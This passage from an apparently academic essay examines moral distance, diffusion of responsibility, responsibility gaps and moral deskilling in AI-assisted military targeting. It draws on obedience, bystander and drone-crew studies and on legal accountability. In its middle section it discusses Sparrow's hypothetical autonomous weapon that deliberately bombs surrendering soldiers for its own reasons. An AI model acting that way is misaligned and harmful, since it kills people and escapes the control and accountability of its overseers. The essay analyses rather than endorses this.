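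Her term also covers the comfort of deferring to a machine, which is how Dobos and colleagues use it. That comfort concerns who carries the responsibility. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whose work she draws on, also combines moral distance and responsibility under one term. He used *moral disengagement* for the ways people switch off the self-censure that normally restrains them. Some of these, such as dehumanising the victims or playing down their injuries, create moral distance. Others, such as shifting responsibility to a superior or spreading it across a group, do not require a change in how a person sees the victims. A high score on a general moral disengagement questionnaire would therefore not show that an officer had become indifferent to the family.

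### Milgram and the learner in the next room

The classic evidence on nearness comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told a participant, the "teacher", to punish a "learner" for mistakes with electric shocks of up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the results of 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants. Six of the versions bear on distance:

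| What separated the teacher from the learner | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A wall, with no cries from the learner | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| A wall, with audible cries | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Nothing: both in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Nothing: the teacher held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| A wall, with audible cries, but the learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
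| A wall, with audible cries, and somebody else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

Hearing the learner suffer made almost no difference to the obedience rate. The rate fell much more when the learner was in the room, and it was lowest when the learner was a friend or relative behind a wall. Social closeness may therefore matter more than physical closeness, although only 20 people took part in the version with friends and relatives.

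In the last version, participants only read out the words for the memory test while another person gave the shocks. This separated participants from the act procedurally, but it also gave them someone to share it with. The high rate could reflect weaker concern, a weaker sense of responsibility, or both.

Cummings writes that 70% of participants refused when the learner was in sight, compared with 35% when he was out of contact. But the 70% comes from the version in which participants had to hold the learner's hand in place, which changes the act as well as the distance because it requires force. When the learner was simply in the same room, 60% refused.

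Haslam and colleagues found that participants in Milgram's experiment were less likely to obey when they were physically close to the learner, had a personal bond with him or gave the shocks directly. Each of these held even after accounting for the other differences between versions of the experiment. But the experimenter often departed from his script, and some participants doubted that the set-up was real. Milgram also ran the versions at different times, so something other than the learner's position may have changed between them.

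Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, addressed the last problem by randomly assigning 160 people to four room arrangements. They stopped the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons. According to SWPS University, where both researchers work, 57 of 80 participants (71%) obeyed every instruction when the learner was in the room with them, compared with 70 of 80 (88%) when he was elsewhere. Nearness therefore also reduced obedience in a randomised test, though a smaller one in which participants did less apparent harm.

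Having the experimenter in the room raised obedience. The most obedient group had the experimenter beside them and the learner behind a wall. The officer in the command post is in a similar position, with her superiors down the corridor and the family 300 kilometres away. If she approves more strikes there than she would near the house, the cause may be her closeness to her superiors. A study of moral distance should therefore keep the officer's distance from her superiors constant.

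### Killing by video link

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested remote killing more directly in 2017, using ladybirds. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how 317 students operated a fake machine that appeared to grind up live insects. Each student received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine properly, but could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine. The rest watched and listened over a video link, and the researchers told half of them that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country.

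Students killed more ladybirds over the link than in the same room. But among the remote students, the machine's supposed location made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that "psychological remoteness" mattered more than distance in space. On that evidence, moving the officer from 300 kilometres away to 3,000 would change little if her screen stayed the same.

The remote students could still see and hear what they were doing, so a picture of the victims was not enough to remove the effect. The experiment cannot show which part of being in the room restrained the other students. They had a sharper view, but they may also have disliked being near the grinder.

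CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), an account from Rutchick's university, adds that students who killed more insects reported fewer negative emotions. Killing may have dulled their feelings, or students who minded less to begin with may have killed more. No independent replication of the main result appears to have been published, and people's reluctance to kill insects may not predict their reluctance to kill people. The study supports the idea that distance can make killing easier, but it cannot show how much distance matters in war.

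A drone can be close to the victims while the person controlling it is far away. In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann found that people judged someone to have a stronger duty to help when that person's *means* of helping were near the victims, even if the person was equally far away. Whether a nearby weapon also increases reluctance to kill is a separate question, but a study should at least record how far both the operator and the weapon are from the victims.

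### Crews who watch their targets

Drone crews are the main evidence against the view that physical distance produces indifference. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of Reaper drone crews, describes how physical and psychological distance grew together through most of the history of weapons. Reaper crews work far from the battlefield but are psychologically closer to their targets because they see them in detail, often for a long time. The Intercept (2021) reports that an analyst who had watched a man "being a normal dad" every day for six months found the strike on him emotionally difficult.

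Cameras designed for finding targets also show pilots families, routines and funerals, and pilots make up stories about the people they follow. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging". One colonel he quotes saw mothers, fathers and children playing football. But Coeckelbergh concedes that the bridging does not generally stop pilots from killing, and to that extent he thinks the argument about moral distance still holds.

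The largest set of interviews comes from an American air force officer. Campo (2015), in *Distance in War*, reports on more than 100 crew members who had killed people with Predator or Reaper drones:

- Nearly three quarters had an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported negative emotions.
- Counting changes in their thinking and social lives as well, 94% reported some psychological response.
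- Some 4% were so averse to killing that they took steps to avoid it, half of them without telling their superiors.
- Twenty-two described a time when they had been directed to strike, felt that something was wrong, and delayed or argued for another course.

Only some of these results measure concern for victims. The crews' strongest emotional connection was to friendly troops on the ground, and their feelings after a kill included pride and excitement. A pilot who is thrilled to have saved an American patrol is mentally engaged in the battle but may still care little about the people the missile hit. The 33% figure for negative emotions is therefore a better measure of concern for victims than the 94% figure.

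The 22 interventions are more informative because they concern decisions. These crews wanted to know whom they were about to hit, and they believed that obeying at once would probably have killed civilians or caused other unintended damage. But their accounts come from memory, and Campo had no comparison group. He says he cannot tell whether drone crews are more or less affected than other combatants. His interviews also cannot show how many strikes the same people would have challenged if they had been close to the target.

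Rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) do not settle the matter either. Campo cites a 2014 air force study in which 4.3% of drone operators had moderate to extreme symptoms. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) compares that figure with 10–18% among personnel returning from deployment and less than 1% among drone operators in military records. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review from Chinese military hospitals, cites a rate of 8.2% within 24 months among US Army drone operators.

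The lower rates among drone crews may mean that remoteness protects them, but not necessarily by making them care less. PTSD often follows a threat to a person's own life, which an operator in Nevada doesn't face. Xue and colleagues also warn that stigma may discourage operators from reporting symptoms, and that the diagnostic criteria may exclude some of them.

Moral injury is a better measure for this purpose. It is the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 375 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. Among the remote combat events in the survey, those involving non-combatants and those that left people feeling responsible had especially strong links to moral injury. This would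 be hard to explain if the crews were indifferent to everyone on the screen, because they would then have no reason to be more troubled by the death of a civilian.

A pilot's distress after a strike, however, doesn't show how reluctant they were to approve it. A pilot can approve a strike easily and be distressed by it for years. The surveys and interviews refute the claim that distance eliminates concern, but they don't show whether it makes killing easier.

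They are also less informative about the officer in the command post than about Reaper crews. Like the crews, she is physically far from the target, but she has spent only fifteen seconds with its file, whereas they have come to know the target over a long period.

### Cold killing and its defenders

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that the greater danger lies in the system around the operator. They examine "systematic killing", in which an organisation classifies people, sorts them into targets and kills them without passion. They find it in colonial wars, the Nazi camps and the American use of body counts in Vietnam, and they see milder versions in autonomous weapons. They explicitly deny that such weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

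In their account, the process degrades both the targets, because a category replaces the individual differences that might have shown that someone was innocent, and the people who do the killing, who have fewer occasions to stop and think. They quote an American intelligence source on the people whom special operations forces hunted with drones: "They're just a 'selector' to an analyst." A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number, used to track someone. The source added that the practice dehumanised people before anyone had asked whether killing them was legitimate.

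In a footnote, Renic and Schwarz say that this dehumanisation operated mainly at the level of policy, and they acknowledge many accounts of intimacy and strain among those who carried out the strikes. So one strike can involve an analyst who knows the target as a phone number and a sensor operator who knows him as a father. An investigator who interviewed only one of them would misunderstand the operation as a whole.

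Their Vietnam example separates the effect of procedure from the effect of distance. American soldiers there often killed at close quarters, yet the demand for a high body count encouraged them to treat almost anyone in local dress as an enemy. Procedure can therefore make victims interchangeable even when the killer can see their faces. But the demand also gave soldiers an incentive to kill, so the example does not show how much of the killing came from that incentive and how much from weakened concern for the victims.

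Renic and Schwarz's argument also covers more than moral distance. Like Güneysu, they draw on Kelman, using three of his conditions: authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. Dehumanisation is a form of moral distance. Under authorisation, however, they discuss people who defer to a computer because it seems superior, and under routinisation they discuss tasks divided so finely that responsibility becomes diffuse. An officer could be subject to any one of these without the others.

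Supporters of autonomous weapons see this lack of emotion as an advantage. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, points out that engineers can build machines without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment or leave them angry and frustrated. Such a machine would not seek revenge for a friend's death, and a human operator far from the fighting may also have less to fear and perhaps less to avenge. Renic and Schwarz accept that atrocities often come from passion, but reply that these weapons would replace the misconduct of volatile individuals with that of cold systems.

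Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of killing. Suppose a force commits ten revenge killings a year and approves five wrongful strikes out of indifference. If remote systems cut the revenge killings to two but raise the wrongful strikes to 20, the force's wrongful killings rise from 15 to 22. If the strikes rise only to eight, its wrongful killings fall to ten. Neither side offers such a count. Renic and Schwarz cite a finding that close to half the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan resulted from human misidentification, which can happen without rage or indifference. Concern still matters in those cases, because someone who cares about the people in a house has a stronger reason to check again.

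Researchers similarly disagree about how autonomous weapons would affect their users. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022), in *A Taste of Armageddon*, consider whether such weapons could spare soldiers moral injury by taking over the killing. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, doubts that they would separate soldiers from the killing so completely. He compares the operator to a commander who carries the moral weight of what his marines do, although he cannot control each shot. His argument is theoretical, and nobody can yet test it on large numbers of operators with long experience of such weapons.

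### When indifference outlasts the separation

Repetition might explain why an officer stays indifferent even when she later meets civilians face to face. Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, studied the effect of repetition over a very short period. According to *The Psychologist*, participants had two 12-second rounds to put woodlice into what looked like an extermination machine. Those who believed the killing was real inserted an average of 4.6 in the first round and 5.4 in the second. Those who knew that no woodlice would die inserted about 5.5 in both rounds.

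The second group did not speed up, so practice with the machine does not explain the increase. The first group seems to have started with some reluctance and lost most of it within half a minute. The experiment does not show whether the reluctance returned the next day, or whether reluctance to kill people fades in the same way.

Lasting indifference seems most likely where officers approve many strikes, never learn what happened to the victims, and follow a procedure that gives them no occasion to ask. But seeing what happens to the victims could also produce it. Xue and colleagues list emotional numbing among the symptoms of drone operators, who watch the aftermath in detail. Years of being overwhelmed by what she sees may cause an operator to stop feeling anything for the people on the screen.

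Researchers could look for a lasting change by repeating the comparison between written files and footage with the same officers. In their first month, the officers might approve nine of 20 wrongful strikes from written files alone, but only four when they also see footage of the family. If after three years they approve nine with or without the footage, seeing the victims no longer restrains them. Asking them which strikes were wrong would show whether they can still recognize a wrongful strike.

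The researchers would also have to follow the officers who leave. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that people who experience the most morally injurious events may be more likely to quit. A unit could then grow more indifferent every year because those who cared most had left, even if none of its members had changed.

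## Separating who feels responsible from who is answerable

An officer who cares about the family and could judge the strike correctly may still not watch the footage because she assumes the analyst has. Psychologists can test that explanation by varying how many people share a task and measuring how much each person does. But no experiment can determine who should answer for the seven deaths. That depends on what the officer and her colleagues had a duty to do, what they knew and what they could have stopped, regardless of how responsible any of them felt.

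### Bystanders on an intercom

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about the strains of college life. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker appeared to have an epileptic seizure. Darley and Latané varied how many other people each student thought were listening and timed how long the student took to go for help.

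| Other listeners | Went for help before the seizure ended | Average time | Calculated chance that at least one listener would have gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the paper to the percentages in the second column, assuming that listeners act independently. Each student became much less likely to help as the group grew, but the calculated chance that at least one would help barely changed. The victim would still have waited longer with more listeners. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had gone for help about half the time, whereas the calculated chance with five listeners was zero. The samples were small, and the 31% is four students out of 13.

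Adding reviewers to a strike therefore needn't make it more dangerous, even if each reviewer becomes less careful, provided they are careless about different files. If the analyst, the legal adviser and the officer all skip the footage whenever the software gives a high score, they protect the family no better than one reviewer would.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Their concern separates diffusion of responsibility from moral distance, which Milgram's version with somebody else giving the shocks could not do. The students also said, wrongly, that the other listeners had not affected what they did. If an investigator asks the officer whether she was relying on the analyst, her answer may also be sincere but wrong.

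Darley and Latané suggest that the presence of others may weaken a person's sense of duty, reduce the blame she expects, or lead her to assume that somebody is already acting. The officer's assumption could be reasonable, because relying on an analyst whose job is to watch the footage, and who nearly always does, is an ordinary division of labour. Researchers could tell some officers that the analyst has watched the footage, tell others that he hasn't, and tell a third group nothing. If the third group behaves like the first, its officers are probably assuming that he has watched it. If officers leave the window closed even when they know that nobody has watched, that assumption can't be the reason.

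### Orders, and advice from a machine

Unlike bystanders, who share a duty as equals, the officer shares hers with a general who gives her orders. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) had women work in pairs, where one could earn a few pence each time she gave the other a painful electric shock. Sometimes she chose freely whether to give the shock, and sometimes an experimenter told her what to do. In one experiment, 20 women rated their own responsibility at 87% when they had chosen and 35% when they had obeyed.

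People who have hurt someone have a reason to play down their responsibility, so the researchers also used an indirect measure. Each key press produced a tone after a short delay, and people tend to perceive such a delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily. The women judged it to last 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they obeyed. This suggests that obeying changed how the act felt, and that the low ratings were not just an excuse. The women always chose freely first and obeyed second, which could have affected the estimates, but the difference persisted in a later experiment that varied which came first.

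*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), the later experiment, also let participants give the orders. Commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5%, and the women who obeyed them rated theirs at 41%. These figures total more than 100%, so people do not seem to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity that one person loses when another gains it. On the indirect measure, however, commanders gave almost the same estimates when they ordered a shock as when they merely watched somebody else choose. The general might sincerely accept responsibility at an inquiry even though giving the order had felt to him much like watching.

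Military life may weaken the sense of agency even when people are free to choose. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, found that orders made little difference to the time estimates of junior cadets and privates, apparently because their sense of agency was already low when they could choose. Senior cadets showed the usual difference. The study compared separate groups at one time, so it cannot prove that training caused either result.

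Advice from a machine has a smaller effect on felt responsibility. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers, acting as drone operators, to decide whether to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. Cutting decision time from 15 seconds to four lowered the rating by only about two points. The researchers report no effect of the AI on how often participants attacked, so people can feel slightly less responsible and still decide much as they would have alone.

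*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) found that an AI adviser swayed cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases. Cadets reported feeling less responsible whether its advice was aggressive or conservative. Lower felt responsibility is therefore not in itself a sign that operators are approving more wrongful strikes.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with one action felt much less responsible for a crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and having that option did not make the single-action group feel as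 responsible as the others. Having a "refuse" button may likewise not make an officer feel fully responsible if the general always overrules her refusals.

Some people may involve a machine in a decision because they can shift blame onto it. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it, and those who involved it gave less. People who had already decided to give little may have involved the AI to avoid blame, so the result doesn't show that involving it caused anyone to give less.

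Dobos and colleagues describe a pessimistic sequence in which people who share a decision with a machine feel less responsible, so they check less and kill the wrong people. None of these experiments tests the whole sequence. The evidence that machine advice affects felt responsibility is stronger than the evidence for the later steps.

### Many hands and unpredictable machines

Even if everybody in the command post felt fully responsible for the strike, it could still be hard to say who should answer for it. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, writing about government in 1980, called this the problem of "many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge individual officials by what they had contributed, what they knew and how free they had been to act otherwise. He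 was dissatisfied both with blaming whoever is at the top and with blaming the organisation as a whole.

On that approach, the number of people involved does not by itself reduce anyone's responsibility, though it can make it harder for an inquiry to identify who is responsible. If the analyst and the officer each had a duty to watch the footage and neither watched it, each failed completely.

A responsibility gap is more troubling because even a perfect inquiry would find nobody who is answerable. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias traces it to machines that learn. We normally blame an operator for what her machine does because she can predict and control it, and excuse her if its brakes fail without warning. Matthias argues that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict its future behaviour, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Society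 then has to either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this worry into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own, and asked whom we could try for the crime. His argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
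2. The weapon's designers cannot, because they built it to make its own choices and may have warned its users of the risks.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because the more autonomous the weapon is, the less an order to use it determines what it attacks.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

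The argument does not apply to the strike on the house, because a human officer approved it. To test the argument, suppose the general sends out an autonomous weapon that uses the same phone data to find the same house and attacks it without anyone approving the strike.

### Who could answer for the weapon

The general could not have known that the weapon would attack this particular house, but he could have known that it would make this kind of mistake, because people lend phones and give them away. If tests showed that 5% of the weapon's targets were wrong, a general who authorised 1,000 attacks would expect about 50 attacks on the wrong target, without knowing which ones. He can answer for accepting that number, and the designers can answer for the tests and for what they told him about the results.

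This reply is weaker when the weapon keeps learning after its tests, since an error rate of 5% in spring may be 30% by autumn. The general could still answer for deploying a weapon whose error rate he couldn't know, or for failing to check it again. But if he tested it carefully, monitored it and had good reason to trust it, and it then failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame.

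It is less clear that this would make using the weapon wrong. Ordinary missiles also malfunction through nobody's fault, and Sparrow's first premise might seem to forbid using them too. He could reply that an autonomous weapon selects its victims, which makes us look for someone to blame in a way that an accident caused by a missile's broken fin does not. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

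Other writers would decide who is answerable for a weapon's actions before anyone uses it. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to do this. Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does.

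A general who signs a blank cheque accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Whether this closes the responsibility gap depends on how well he understands and controls the weapon. If he has studied it, can restrict where it operates and can withdraw it, he is accepting responsibility for his own decisions, but if he can neither understand nor recall it, he has only volunteered to be punished. The victims' relatives would then have someone to accuse, and the army would have a strong reason to be careful about what it buys, but he would not have done what they accused him of.

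Assigning responsibility to an institution avoids some of that unfairness. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a drone that clears a room ahead of its human team, misclassifies someone in a split second and kills them. No team member could reliably intervene that fast, so holding the commander fully responsible would be unfair. The institution had much longer to think when it decided to work this way. It can pay compensation and change its procedures, though this may not satisfy relatives who want a person to admit fault.

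### The nearest human

Sometimes an inquiry holds someone responsible too readily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who had little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame placed on the operator protects the system and those who designed it.

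The officer could easily become one. Suppose the general expects 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift. That gives the officer 72 seconds for each, but watching the footage takes two minutes. If a court-martial convicts her and nobody asks about the quota, she will carry the general's share of the blame as well as any of her own. She may have some, since she could have reported that the pace made checking impossible.

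In a chapter on civilian harm caused by humans and AI working together, Devitt expects the public to punish operators after such incidents because it wants somebody to be accountable. She adds "cooked apples" to the existing categories of "bad apples", who commit war crimes deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost their ability to make decisions. Cooked apples are good soldiers whom the military has put in a situation where they cannot reasonably act well.

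| Problem | Who should answer | How it could arise in the command post |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of responsibility | Several people, each for their own part | The analyst knew that the commander had given his phone away, the general ignored tests showing that such errors were common, and the officer had time to look |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody, though it seems somebody should | Everyone checked what they could, the footage showed an empty house, and carefully tested software failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen |
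| Misplaced burden | Somebody other than the person who takes the blame | The general's quota left no time to check, but the inquiry punishes only the officer |

Public opinion is a poor guide to which of these has happened. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people readily blame robots, and partly excuse superiors in the chain of command who worked with an autonomous system instead of another human. This helps predict how people will react to an incident, but it doesn't establish whether they are right to excuse the superiors, which is a moral question.

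### What an inquiry needs to know

Two officers might each approve the strike on the house after 15 seconds without opening the footage. The first had standing orders to watch it and plenty of time to do so. The second had no access to it, and her general had told her to approve anything above a certain score. The first officer should answer for the strike, and the second should answer for much less of it, if any.

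So an experiment can show automation bias without showing who is to blame for it. The first officer may have deferred to the software just as Mosier and Skitka described, but she is still answerable because watching the footage was her job. A correct outcome can also come about without anyone having decided on it. If the software ranks the house next door too low to forward, the family living there survives even though nobody in the command post decided to spare them.

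How responsible people feel does not closely match how much control they have. In the last emergency that Faas and colleagues staged, the drone crashed whichever action participants chose, yet those who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one. Caspar and colleagues say that their 2016 findings do not legitimise the defence of merely following orders. A reduced sense of control may explain why people obey, but society can still expect them to resist.

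An inquiry should establish what authority each person had. The officer could refuse an individual strike, but only the general could change the score a target needed to go forward. The legal adviser had cleared a category of target, and he should not have to answer for a strike on a house he never saw unless he had a duty to review it.

It should also establish what they knew and what they should have known. Devitt holds that people who lack information are not to blame unless they prevented themselves from getting it. The officer did not know that there were children in the house, but she could have opened the footage with one click. Her ignorance is a weak excuse if she had time to look, and a much better one if the software had removed the footage from her file.

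Officers may also lack the *ability to intervene*. An officer who can refuse a strike in theory may have a general who overrules every refusal, or software that allows only half a second for a veto. Investigators could check how often officers in the unit had refused strikes and what happened to those strikes.

All of this depends on records of the orders on pace, the test results the general received, the file as it appeared on the officer's screen, and what she opened. Records do not make anyone responsible, and named authorisers and audit logs have limits as remedies. But without records, an inquiry may report that nobody was responsible when it has only failed to find out who was.

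### When deference becomes a defence

Automation bias can also affect whether the officer has committed a crime. According to *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023), this depends on the mental element of the offence, the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Effect of sincere trust in the machine |
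|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Usually defeats the charge, because the operator believed the target was lawful |
| Conscious recklessness: she saw the risk and accepted it | Defeats the charge if the risk never occurred to her |
| Negligence: she took an unjustifiable risk, whether or not she noticed it | May be no defence, if a reasonable person would have checked |
| Nothing about her state of mind (strict liability) | No defence |

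The International Criminal Court normally requires proof of intent and knowledge. To convict the officer of intentionally attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to show that she knew the people in the house were civilians and meant to attack them. She thought she was attacking a commander. Her mistake did not have to be reasonable, only honest, although a wildly unreasonable mistake may suggest that she is lying.

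Opening the footage would not necessarily have made her easier to convict. If she had seen the children but assumed the software had good evidence of a commander inside, a prosecutor could have charged her with launching an attack that would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. But the court's rules for that crime require her to have actually judged the harm excessive, and Coco thinks an operator who trusts the machine will probably not have made that judgment.

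This can favour officers who defer completely to the software. An officer who suspects that the software is wrong and approves the strike anyway could be guilty where recklessness is enough, as it was at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, while one who trusts it so fully that the risk never occurs to her may be innocent. One proposal is to count "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover somebody who realises that a fact is very likely and avoids confirming it so that she can deny knowing it. The International Criminal Court has not adopted that reading in any case, and it wouldn't cover an officer who suspected nothing.

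The general may also escape conviction. Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but on the usual view a subordinate must actually have committed a crime. If the officer's honest mistake means that she committed none, the general probably can't be convicted on this basis either.

These rules predate software. A soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter through binoculars also lacks the intent to attack a civilian. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller compares human mistakes with those involving autonomous weapons to challenge the argument that such weapons create an accountability gap. The comparison shows that unpunished mistakes are not new, but it is less reassuring if armies adopt systems that lead many more people to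 make honest mistakes about many more targets.

An acquittal also doesn't show that there is a *moral* responsibility gap. The officer may deserve blame for carelessness, and her army may be able to discipline her, even if she is not a war criminal. Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that nobody should face criminal liability for an autonomous weapon's violation unless somebody acted wilfully, and she looks to state liability for accountability outside criminal law. A state can owe reparations for a strike even when no court could find any individual guilty of a crime.

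Coco suggests that lawmakers consider new offences based on negligence or strict liability, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) rejects strict liability. A negligence offence would at least let a court consider whether the officer should have opened the window. Coco adds that accountability might make operators more careful, citing early studies in which it reduced automation bias, though other researchers dispute that conclusion. But the officer's carelessness is easy to prove from a screen log, while the general's is spread over months of meetings about thresholds and quotas. Unless prosecutors also examine those meetings, the new offence could turn more officers into moral crumple zones.

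## What the moral deskilling claim says and what it must show

Critics who warn of moral deskilling think that years of approving a machine's choices, or a career that began with the machine already in place, could leave an officer unable to tell a justified strike from a wrongful one. If they are right, a court deciding whether the officer was careless cannot simply assume that she could have judged the footage correctly if she had opened it. Vallor made this argument about soldiers in 2013. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extended it to new media and social robots, and added that the same technologies might build moral skills.

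### The parts of a moral skill

Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, define practical wisdom as the ability to recognise and weigh the morally important features of a situation and then deliberate well about how to act. Moral skill has similar parts, and an officer may be good at some and bad at others:

- *Noticing.* She sees that children are entering the house and that nobody there resembles the commander.
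- *Weighing.* She can compare the children's probable deaths with what the army would gain by killing one mid-level commander.
- *Judging.* She concludes that this strike would be wrong, though a strike on the commander alone on a road might not be.
- *Acting.* She knows whom to call, what evidence to send, and when to ask for a delay instead of a cancellation.

Noticing is hard to reduce to a checklist. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that software may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss a reason to hesitate, such as that he is bathing. Acting well also takes know-how. Vallor gives the example of honesty, which involves wanting to tell the truth and also learning whom to tell, when, and how much.

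Vallor considers moral skill necessary for virtue but not sufficient. An officer who refuses wrongful strikes only when an inspector is in the room has the skill but not the virtue. The skill is still necessary, because an officer who cares deeply about the family but cannot weigh their deaths against a military gain may fail them just as badly. Losing the skill would therefore be enough to undermine an officer's virtue.

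Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that moral skill and motive separate neatly. Aristotle listed knowledge, the right motive and a settled character as requirements of a virtuous act, but the list doesn't show that people first build skills and then add the motive. In the Aristotelian tradition, a person's character also shapes what they see. An officer who has stopped caring about families might therefore fail to notice the children, and would look deskilled. To find out whether she has lost the skill, researchers could give her a reason to concentrate, such as an exam that counts towards promotion. If she then picks out everything that matters, she still has the skill.

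### Vallor's argument step by step

Vallor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People acquire moral skill by making moral decisions repeatedly, learning from the results and accepting correction from people who already have the skill.
2. Automated systems take over decisions about whom to attack, when, and with how much force.
3. Supervising those systems requires a much narrower set of skills, so it does not replace the lost practice.
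4. Nothing else in military life fully replaces it either.
5. Soldiers who work this way will therefore lose the skill or never acquire it.
6. Someone who has never learned to make such decisions cannot properly judge a machine's, so human supervisors will be unable to correct it.

Practice, in this argument, requires feedback as well as repetition. The officer has approved recommendations for three years, but if nobody told her which strikes had killed the wrong people, she had little to learn from. Officers who chose targets before the software arrived may not have heard the results either. If so, the software deprived officers of less practice than Vallor's argument suggests.

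Vallor shows how far machines could take over such decisions by describing an algorithm developed at West Point to rank targets in a terrorist network. It tended to rate mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She then imagines officers relying on similar algorithms to choose between killing and capture, and to pick the weapon. The officers might become technical specialists who pass the results down the chain of command. Even if they distrusted the algorithms, they would lose practice because they would no longer make the decisions themselves.

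Her claim that supervision is a narrower task is true of some jobs but not others. She has in mind a supervisor who has dozens or hundreds of robots and a fraction of a second for each veto, and who may have less discretion than an air traffic controller. But an officer practises most of the skill if she has ten minutes for each file, writes down her own view before seeing the software's recommendation, and later learns what the strike did. Either job could involve a decision-support system.

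The last step is the weakest. In 2013 Vallor required a supervisor to have experience of the same or a similar kind of decision. Hovd quotes a stronger version from her later paper, in which supervisors must have more experience and practical wisdom than whatever they supervise. But a supervisor can catch many errors without meeting either requirement, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. For example, an officer who could never have drawn up a target list can still see that the people on the screen are children.

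She has no such shortcut when the dispute is about weighing. To check whether seven probable deaths are too many for one mid-level commander, she has to make that judgment herself. Wood and Rebera suggest that operators can get to know a system as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. That would help her decide when to distrust the software, but not what to do about the house once she does.

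### If the machine decides better

Vallor thinks the loss of moral skill would matter even if software came to choose targets more justly than any officer, though she accepts that any moral assessment would have to count the resulting fall in civilian deaths. People regret the decline of a craft even when factories make equally good products, and she considers moral skills far more valuable than crafts.

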